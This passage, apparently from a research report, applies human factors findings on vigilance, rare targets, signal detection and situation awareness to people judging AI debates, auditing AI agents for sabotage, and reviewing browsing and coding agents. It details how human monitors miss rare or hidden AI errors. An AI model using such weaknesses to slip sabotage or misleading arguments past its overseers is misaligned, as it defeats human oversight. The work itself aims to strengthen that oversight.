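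Recchia and colleagues call this only a possibility and offer two others. Many of the suggested questions were poor, and the subjects may have been too specialised for anyone to learn in the time. They recorded probabilities, verdicts and written reasons, but not workload, so they could not compare the three explanations. Time pressure is another possible explanation. The two waves of participants received different instructions on whether to start the 20-minute timer before or after reading the question and guidance. If the timer was running while people read the guidance, the guided group had less time left for research.

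NASA-TLX has separate scales for mental demand and time pressure, so ratings from both groups might have helped narrow the possible explanations. If the guided group had reported no more of either, overload would have been an unlikely explanation. Participants recorded their screens as they worked, so the team could even have collected the ratings afterwards by playing the recordings back to them. NASA reports that in two simulator studies, people who rated their workload while watching a replay gave ratings close to those they had given at the time.

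After doing their research, people in the guided group had moved as far towards the AI's wrong answers as the other group, and less far towards its right ones. If overload caused this difference, it seems to have made people hesitate rather than defer to the AI. There was reason to expect more deference, since *Confirmation bias* cites a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera that found cognitive load makes automation bias worse.

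### Better informed or working harder

A new protocol can raise accuracy by giving judges better information or by making them work harder, and it is hard to tell which from accuracy alone. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, better information is the more likely explanation for debate's advantage, because the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies and judges said the debates were easier.

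Protocols that fail are just as hard to interpret. Recchia and colleagues' guidance may have failed because it contained little useful information, or because people were too overloaded to use what it contained. The designer should write better questions in the first case and keep only the best two in the second. Similarly, nobody knows whether Carro and colleagues' 100-word limit on debaters' turns spared the judges effort or only deprived them of information. An experimenter could find out by running the same debates at two lengths and asking the judges, before they learn the answer, how hard each one was.

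## Sustained attention and rare errors

People who check AI outputs all day have to stay alert for mistakes even when almost every output is fine. Human factors researchers study this with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for a rare signal among many harmless events. Few oversight experiments resemble these tasks, because the AI in them is usually wrong in a quarter to half of cases.

### How attention fades

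The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of signals as they spend longer watching for them. Norman Mackworth, who had studied the radar operators, measured it with a device that psychologists call the Mackworth clock. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. A few times in each half hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Anyone paying attention could see a double jump. During a two-hour watch, people missed about one in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and Shalev revisited them in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022).

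In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued that such tasks are demanding, whereas psychologists had once thought people failed at them because there was too little to do. People rate the workload as high on NASA-TLX, and they often finish more distressed and less engaged than they began. On this account, continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover, and performance drops when too little is left for the task. In support, a 1995 meta-analysis found that people's ability to distinguish signals from other events declines more on harder tasks. Researchers still dispute the theory, but an employer shouldn't assume that checking a long run of good answers gives a judge a rest.

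In experiments, most of the vigilance decrement appears within 20 to 30 minutes, even in people who start out rested, so it is more specific than ordinary tiredness. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the term to a laboratory worker who is less safe at 9 p.m. than at 9 a.m., but a long day could explain that difference.

A judge who overlooks the decisive sentence in a 600-word debate may have skimmed or misunderstood it, which can happen even in the first debate of the morning, before attention has had time to decline. Michael and colleagues' tag for "judge inattentiveness" covers such mistakes whatever their cause. To find a vigilance decrement, an experimenter has to show the same people comparable errors early and late in a session and check whether they miss more of the late ones.

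### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to search each picture. In 2005, when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The frequency of each type of target matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A judge could similarly miss a flaw that an AI very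 occasionally hides in its code, even if the AI often makes other errors, such as getting dates wrong.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

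The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and read all the cases in about three hours. Evans and colleagues note that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The comparison is therefore good evidence that rarity matters, but not of exactly how much.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* discusses another approach, related to planting test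 errors among a judge's cases.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory precisely defines sensitivity and response criterion. In its simplest form, it represents the judge's impression of how suspicious an output is as a number x. For good outputs, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bad outputs, the distribution has the same shape but mean d′. The distance between the two means, d′, is the judge's sensitivity.

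The judge calls an output bad if x is above some cut-off k. The two error rates are then

miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below y. A miss is a bad output that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a good output that the judge calls bad. A neutral judge puts the cut-off halfway between the two means, at d′/2. The response criterion, c, is the distance of the actual cut-off from that point:

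c = k − d′/2

Nobody can observe x, but an experimenter can work backwards from the verdicts. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), the same formula as for Jain and colleagues' raters, and the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here H is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, F is the false alarm rate, and z is the inverse of Φ.

A neutral judge with a sensitivity of 2 has a cut-off k of 1, so the judge misses Φ(−1), or 16%, of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of good ones. When half of all outputs are bad, no other cut-off gives higher accuracy.

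Now suppose only 1% of outputs are bad. Out of 10,000 outputs, the neutral judge misses 16 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly rejects about 1,570 of the 9,900 good ones. The judge's accuracy is 84%, compared with 99% for someone who accepts everything without reading it.

The best criterion depends on how rare bad outputs are and how much a miss matters:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(p × w)]

where p is the share of outputs that are bad and w is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. A judge who only wants to maximise accuracy treats the two errors alike, so w = 1. With p = 0.01, c is half the natural logarithm of 99, or about 2.3. That judge misses Φ(1.3), or about 90%, of the bad outputs. The table shows how the best criterion for the same judge changes when misses count for more.

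| Weight of a miss (w) | Criterion (c) | Bad outputs missed, out of 100 | Good outputs rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 56 | about 160 |
| 99 | 0 | 16 | about 1,570 |

In the first row, the judge makes 95 mistakes, only five fewer than someone who accepts everything. A laboratory that pays judges only for accuracy would therefore give them almost no reason to read the outputs. In the last row, the judge catches 84 bad outputs but rejects nearly 19 good ones for each one caught, and somebody has to check every rejection. The right balance depends on the harm a bad output could do. Judges can't work that out from a bonus for correct answers, so the laboratory has to tell them.

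Judges who report probabilities could partly avoid this problem. A calibrated judge could say that an output has a 3% chance of being bad, and the laboratory could decide whether 3% is too high. With misses weighted at 99, the cut-off would be 1%. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule already rewards honest probabilities, which is an advantage over asking for a simple verdict. But people may find it very hard to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues raised any probability below 1% to 1% before calculating log-odds. This makes little difference when a quarter of answers are wrong, but it would erase useful distinctions if bad answers were much rarer.

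### Caution or wandering attention

Most research on rare targets suggests that rarity mainly affects people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were rare and searches in which they appeared about half the time. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, so the true average may be lower.

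The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. The opposite happens in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback. As one category becomes rare, they start to include borderline cases in it. A judge who rarely saw a harmful answer might begin to reject harmless ones in the same way. In visual searches, however, removing feedback has generally weakened the shift without reversing it.

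The criterion shift might be smaller in real oversight than in a laboratory test with rare errors and constant feedback, because real overseers would seldom learn the right answer. It might not disappear, though, since the radiologists in the clinic received no feedback on the added cancers they missed.

The radiologists' results also suggest that criterion is only part of the explanation. A rough calculation from their error rates gives a criterion of −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic, so they did become more reluctant to report cancer. But their estimated sensitivity also fell, from 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic. The calculation pools several people, and the difference in false alarms (27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic) could be due to chance. Still, the radiologists were clearly not just maximising accuracy, because at a sensitivity of 1.4 and a cancer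 rate of 1%, that would have meant missing almost every cancer.

Wandering attention could explain a drop in both figures. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. Each person did 1,420 searches at their own pace and without feedback. After a quarter of the searches, they said whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses.

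This result is hard to reconcile with a pure change in criterion, but an experimenter who sees only verdicts could easily mistake lapses of attention for such a change. Suppose a neutral judge with a sensitivity of 2 stops paying attention to 30% of outputs and accepts all of those. The judge now catches 0.7 × 84% = 59% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 0.7 × 16% = 11% of good ones. The formulas give a sensitivity of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.5, so the judge appears more cautious about rejecting outputs even though the only change is that the judge no longer reads some of them.

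Paying judges more for catching bad outputs should lead those whose criterion for flagging is too strict to flag more. It may do less for judges whose minds wander without their noticing, who may need shorter sessions or more varied work.

### How often the AI is wrong

The error rate people see differs a lot between oversight experiments and real oversight. A consultant is wrong half the time, and the AI in Recchia and colleagues' experiments was wrong a quarter of the time. In the first of those experiments, each person had only one wrong answer to catch, and the main task took a median of 29 minutes, about as long as the decrement usually takes to appear in the laboratory. For the same judge with a sensitivity of 2, the accuracy-maximising criterion changes as follows.

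| Share of answers that are wrong | Criterion (c) | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in consultancy | 0 | 16% |
| 25%, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% |

These figures describe an ideal judge who knows the error rate and cares only about accuracy. Real people usually shift less, but the direction is well established. Consultancy results therefore probably overstate how many errors judges would catch if the AI were nearly always right. For example, Rahman and colleagues' consultancy judges would probably reject an even smaller share of wrong answers from a consultant who was wrong one time in ten.

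Debate has an underrated advantage when errors are rare. The judge chooses between two answers, one of which is always wrong, and so never has to decide whether there is an error. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 who compares two independent impressions will choose correctly Φ(2/√2), or 92%, of the time, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. This advantage holds only if the judge doesn't know which answer the AI originally gave. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will always be true, since judges may see the output they are evaluating or guess which side the model favors. A judge who knows that one side is right 99% of the time has a strong incentive to pick that side.

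Rare errors are most likely to be a problem when people audit an AI's work for sabotage. AISI expects automated filters to do most of the checking, with people confirming any costly response. It warns that auditors may see data that is "nearly all fine", which would make it hard to stay attentive. It invites researchers to measure the resulting biases and find ways to reduce them.

A filter makes errors less rare for the auditor, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. A filter that flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones will send the auditor 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. This raises the error rate the auditor sees from 0.1% to about 8%, but the auditor still reads about 11 harmless actions for every harmful one. The auditor never sees the other ten harmful actions.

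Jain and colleagues' routing rule had a similar effect. The AI fact-checker was wrong on 40% of the sentences routed to people, compared with 12% of all sentences. But more than half of its errors were in sentences that the system would accept without human review. Routing can therefore make the work less monotonous, but it can't help people catch errors that the AI makes confidently.

### Ratings by time on task

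Jain and colleagues also had unusually good data for studying the decrement. In their first round, 475 people gave nearly 20,000 ratings, an average of 42 each. To control for differences in speed, the team analysed only each person's first 28 ratings, which removed almost half the total. They kept each person's first 42 when comparing ways of presenting the AI's work.

This was a reasonable way to stop fast raters from dominating the results, but it removed the ratings that people gave after the most work, where fatigue would be easiest to find. The remaining ratings still cover enough time for a typical vigilance decrement to appear. At the average speed, 28 ratings took just over an hour in the first round, and 42 took about three hours in the comparison of displays. Jain and colleagues did not report whether accuracy changed with a rating's position in the session.

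A reanalysis could check this if the team recorded when each person started and stopped. The start times matter because people could return for another session, so someone's 25th rating might have been their first of the day. Practice could hide any fatigue, since these raters improved between rounds. Comparing the same point in a person's first and second sessions would help separate the effects of practice and fatigue.

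### Does this apply to judging arguments?

Judging a debate differs a lot from watching Mackworth's clock. The pointer's double jump is over in a moment, but a transcript stays on the screen until the judge has finished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and reading medical scans. A debate is also more interesting to follow than a moving pointer, and the judge can ask questions or take a break.

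Some human factors researchers doubt that laboratory results transfer well even to jobs that consist of monitoring. Mackie raised the issue in 1987, and one reason for doubt is that people in such jobs often get breaks that laboratory participants don't. Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) goes further and argues that experimenters partly create the decrement by forcing people to monitor. Participants typically have to watch a dull display that they can't control. On this view, they grow less willing to attend to an imposed task but don't necessarily lose the ability to do it.

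Letting people work at their own pace does not protect them from the effects of rarity, since the radiologists and the people searching for Ts both set their own pace. But neither experiment measured how performance changed over a session. The best evidence on that comes from longer and more varied monitoring tasks.

At the University of Central Florida, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The students also answered messages, watched for unidentified aircraft and checked the drones' status. In the hardest task, software marked the enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to open the image and confirm or overrule the recommendation. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. The software was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

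With the less reliable software, students' accuracy on the tank task held up fairly well for 45 minutes and then fell for about an hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see on the map that the drones were almost home. With the more reliable software, the drop was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on an easier task, counting green diamonds, held up much better. The students also let more images expire after the first 45 minutes, but they rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, so they were not overloaded.

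This task resembles assisted judging because a person has to repeatedly accept or reject a machine's recommendation. On the tank task, tired students relied on the software less, even when it was usually right, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers suggest that checking the software felt like extra work, so tired students ignored it. A tired judge might similarly stop reading an AI's critiques rather than accept them all.

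The experiment also lends some support to the sceptics. The decrement came later than it usually does in simpler tasks, possibly because the task was more varied. In an earlier drone simulation, the decrement disappeared when participants could destroy the threats they detected. The students in this experiment were not trained operators, their accuracy was erratic early on, and each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine tank images. The images also expired, whereas a debate transcript stays available. The software's errors were fairly common, so the experiment does not show what happens when errors are both rare and spread over a long session.

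The tank task results show why a short oversight experiment could miss a decline in accuracy. A 45-minute session might have ended before the decline began. A two-hour session that reported only the first and last 15 minutes would also have found no decline. If judges can see how many questions remain, they may also try harder near the end, and the experimenter would need results from the middle of the session to detect a decline.

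The auditing that AISI describes is the oversight task closest to this kind of monitoring, especially if auditors have to approve an AI agent's actions as they arrive. Rating thousands of short answers is also fairly close. Judging one debate, or questioning a model about a single problem, is quite different. Judging debates for six hours a day falls in between, because each debate may be interesting enough to hold the judge's attention, but the judge still has to read the last one as carefully as the first.

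## Situation awareness and following what an AI is doing

A judge can read every line of a debate and still lose track of which points matter. Human factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. They developed the concept largely for pilots, who have to track rapidly changing situations, so it suits fast-changing oversight tasks much better than static ones.

### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

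The most widely used definition of situation awareness, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant parts of a situation, Level 2 is understanding what they mean for the person's goals, and Level 3 is predicting what will happen next. An air traffic controller at Level 1 knows each aircraft's position and heading. At Level 2 the controller realises that two of them are on converging paths, and at Level 3 predicts that they will be too close in about two minutes.

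Situation awareness goes out of date quickly, unlike general knowledge. An air traffic controller remembers the rules for separating aircraft from one shift to the next, but must keep track of where the aircraft are. Situation awareness also differs from confidence, because a controller who has forgotten about an aircraft has no reason to feel unsure. Conklin and colleagues note that an overloaded operator can fail to notice a genuine alert without showing any outward sign.

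People can also be fully aware of a situation and still make the wrong decision. In nearly half of the debates Michael and colleagues examined in which the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had not used important evidence. A judge could have followed such a debate perfectly and still been wrong, and guessing without following it at all would have given a 50% chance of being right.

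### Asking people what is going on

Endsley's test, SAGAT, takes place in a simulator. Researchers work with experienced operators to list questions covering what someone doing the job needs to know at each level of situation awareness. During the session, they stop the simulation at moments the participant can't predict and blank the screens. The participant answers some of the questions before the simulation resumes. Afterwards, the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of those moments.

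*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes a version for air traffic controllers in which the first task, each time the simulation stops, is to mark all the aircraft in and around the sector on a map. An experienced observer judges the controllers' answers to questions about the future, because the simulator's record doesn't contain the correct answers.

Critics object that a blank screen makes SAGAT a memory test, and that the pauses may disrupt the task. In flight simulations, Endsley found that the pauses did not noticeably change performance and that pilots could still answer several minutes into a pause. But someone who knows exactly where to look for a fact may not need to remember it.

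The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids this problem by leaving the display on. The operator signals readiness for a question, hears it while the task continues, and answers as quickly as possible. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to find it. However, a question can draw attention to something the operator had overlooked, and busy operators may put off answering until their workload drops. Endsley later reviewed studies of both methods and found SAGAT more sensitive, but she developed SAGAT and so is not a neutral reviewer.

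It is much easier to ask people to rate their own awareness. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much the task demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had available (S) and how well they understood the situation (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

A judge who gives ratings of 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for available attention scores 5. A judge who missed the decisive claim could easily give the same ratings, because people can't report what they don't know they missed. The formula also mixes workload into the score, so a judge scores lower on a more demanding debate even if they follow it just as well. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that self-ratings often diverge from objective measures.

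Military testers have no single standard way to measure situation awareness, even though the systems they test are commonly required to maintain or improve it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023).

### Out of the loop

People who hand a task over to a machine often struggle to take it back when the machine fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Possible causes include fading skills, complacency, poorer feedback from the system and a loss of situation awareness.

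In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the role of situation awareness with a car navigation task. They varied how much participants were helped by an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using rules taken from specialists. The system's role ranged from none to making every decision. In between, it made suggestions, acted with participants' approval, or acted unless they vetoed it. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

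After the failure, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. The loss was mainly at Level 2, as they had perceived the relevant facts but understood them less well. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

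However, automation does not always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, describes an experiment with 30 people that varied which parts of a simulated control task a computer took over. Having the computer carry out the chosen actions improved performance while everything worked, but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. Having the computer choose between options raised people's awareness and reduced their workload.

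A debate judge has no task to take back, since nobody expects the judge to write the next speech. The problem applies much more directly to someone who lets an AI agent do a piece of work and then has to correct it.

### Is it a real explanation?

Saying that a pilot crashed because of lost situation awareness explains nothing if the crash is the only evidence of the loss. John Flach warned about this circular reasoning in 1995, and Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that terms like situation awareness and complacency belong to folk psychology, the everyday theories people use to explain each other's behavior. Such terms sound scientific, but researchers often replace one vague label with another instead of breaking it down into things they can measure. Because the terms fit almost any failure, explanations that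 rely on them are also very hard to prove wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can and do measure situation awareness separately from performance. In a simulator, researchers know where each aircraft is, so they can check an operator's answer about its position regardless of how well the operator performs. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that the concept helps designers choose a remedy. An overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, while one who has time to spare but misunderstands the situation may need a better display.

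The reply applies to awareness that researchers measure before they know the outcome, but not to explanations people construct afterwards. Oversight researchers could easily make the same circular argument. Michael and colleagues' tag for "judge inattentiveness" comes close, because they had no independent evidence of what the judge had noticed at the time.

Level 2 also remains partly open to the criticism. Researchers can check an answer about an aircraft's position against the record, but what a situation means is often a matter of judgment, so they have to confirm that experts agree before marking an answer wrong.

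### Awareness of a debate

Endsley defined situation awareness for situations that change. A finished transcript, like those in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, doesn't change, so people judging one could reread any part and would have no further events to predict. "Reading comprehension" adequately describes the skill they would need.

Situation awareness is a more useful concept for the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, because their judges had to decide after each round whether to continue and what to ask. The argument changed with every turn, and the value of another round depended on what the debaters were likely to say, so Level 3, the ability to project what will happen next, has a practical use here.

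An invented example shows what a SAGAT-style test might look like. Two debaters disagree about why the captain in a story turned the ship back. Ana says there was a fuel leak, and quotes the engineer's report of it. Ben says the owners ordered the ship home, and quotes their radio message. In the second round, Ana points out that the message arrived after the ship had turned. Ben ignores this and replies that the crew had repaired the leak before the turn. He adds that the captain burned the message. The experimenter pauses the debate before Ana's next turn and asks the judge the following questions.

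| Level | Question | Correct answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which claim has a debater had the chance to answer but left unanswered? | The message arrived after the ship had turned | The transcript |
| 2 | If that claim is true, how does it affect Ben's case? | The message can't have caused the turn | Agreement among expert readers |
| 2 | If the crew had repaired the leak, would that show that the owners ordered the ship home? | No, it would only weaken Ana's explanation | Agreement among expert readers |
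| 3 | Which claim is Ana most likely to contest next? | The crew had repaired the leak before the turn | Ana's next turn, or predictions by expert readers |

Ana hasn't answered Ben's claims about the repair and the burned message either, but she hasn't had a turn yet. A judge who doesn't realize this might wrongly count her silence against her.

None of the questions is about who is right. A judge could answer all four correctly and still choose the wrong side if, say, Ana had lied about when the message arrived and Ben had failed to notice. The score therefore doesn't depend on the verdict, which avoids the circularity. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25% on average, so a judge who gets 70% right has earned (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% of the marks available above chance.

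The comparison with flying is strained, partly because it is harder to determine whether a claim has been answered than where an aircraft is. For example, Ben might say that he mentioned the burned message because it suggests an earlier order. At least two people would therefore have to code each transcript, and the experimenter would have to drop questions on which they disagreed.

Hiding the transcript would also test judges' memory of it, which they don't normally need because they can scroll back. Leaving it on the screen and timing the answers, as in SPAM, would be more realistic. But a slow answer could mean that the judge was lost or was checking carefully.

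Judges would soon learn what questions to expect, and after two or three pauses they might start keeping a list of unanswered claims. This might well improve their verdicts. The questions would then be a useful addition to the protocol but a poor measure of how people judge without them.

The biggest difference between a debate and a cockpit is that a debater may be trying to mislead the judge, whereas faulty instruments mislead a pilot by accident. The judge in this example wants to know about the story but can see only what Ana and Ben present, so the judge can be fully aware of the debate and still have a completely false picture of the story.

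### Reviewing an agent that browses the web

An AI agent's work is closer to what Endsley had in mind. An agent may change files, web pages or shopping carts over dozens of steps, and a person may need to step in before it finishes. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses for this reason.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find an agent's mistakes. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and runs code. It shows the user a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. The paper reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

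In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and talked through what they were doing. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza was wrong, as were five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts were wrong. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Only three of them noticed.

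Some of these failures fit Endsley's levels fairly well. One participant failed to perceive the real state of the cart, because they read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. This participant had seen and understood the problem, so better awareness would not have helped.

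In the follow-up study, participants reviewed completed tasks with three new summaries of the trace, which the researchers had prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" design explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" design listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Eight of the participants had taken part in the first study.

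| Summary | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. They could follow and agree with its plan, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out a particular step. An overview can evidently make people feel they understand the work without showing them what went wrong.

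For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

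| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught exactly as many mistakes with either display, but with the new one they were more confident about the mistakes they missed. They also seemed to catch mistakes faster with the new display, but with so few participants, there may be no real difference in speed.

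The display marked satisfied requirements with green ticks based on the agent's own reasoning, so a tick could be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence. They also think free access to the web may have reduced the difference between the displays, since many participants redid the task themselves.

### Code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only when something went wrong. Several had relaxed after a run of successes. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

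The team then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, test it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

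One silent defect was that a program for adding up a gym member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in all but six cases, so inactivity was rarely the problem. The researchers coded messages, tests and other actions to find out how far each person got.

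| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Never produced evidence that could expose the defect, and left it in | 34 |
| Produced such evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Produced such evidence and fixed the defect | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

Most failures therefore happened before people had any evidence of the defect to interpret. They reran the same example, asked the agent to check its own work, or tested for a problem the code didn't have. They still rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a defect in.

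Self-ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when the researchers compared them with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A self-rating might therefore help show when someone is checking less than usual, but it is a poor way to compare people.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably. The team collected NASA-TLX ratings after each task, but the published results do not include the scores.

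Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often people would catch defects in other code. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, so either practice or this feedback could explain the improvement.

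An obvious failure may have briefly made people more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, and different orders involved different tasks, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Awareness inferred from mistakes

Neither team tested situation awareness directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored people's verdicts, measured their time and confidence, and analysed what they said about their decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Endsley and Kiris but inferred the quality of oversight from what people did and whether they fixed the defect.

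People's actions and results are an imperfect guide to what they are aware of. In the five cases where people produced revealing evidence but didn't recognise the defect, they may have overlooked the program's output or misunderstood it. Asking them what total the program had returned, and what it should have returned, would have shown which. A good result doesn't establish awareness either, because someone who tells the agent to check for unusual cases may get a defect fixed without learning that it was there.

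Awareness of an agent's work would be easier to test than awareness of a debate. An experimenter could have paused the aquarium task halfway through and asked where the child's ticket price came from, whether the total would change if the family lived in Washington State, and what the agent was about to do next. Most of the answers could be checked against a record, as in a flight simulator, but the experimenter would have to use the browser's record because the pizza order showed that the agent's own trace can be wrong.

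## Designing an oversight experiment with human factors measures

None of the main oversight experiments measured judges' workload, awareness and error detection together. Aviation researchers have more practice at combining such measures, and a recent US Army study shows how to do it and what can go wrong.

### An experiment with 24 pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied how a machine should take over tasks from a busy pilot. At the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators did four computer tasks at once: turning off warning lights, retuning a radio, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks, but only did them about as well as a novice.

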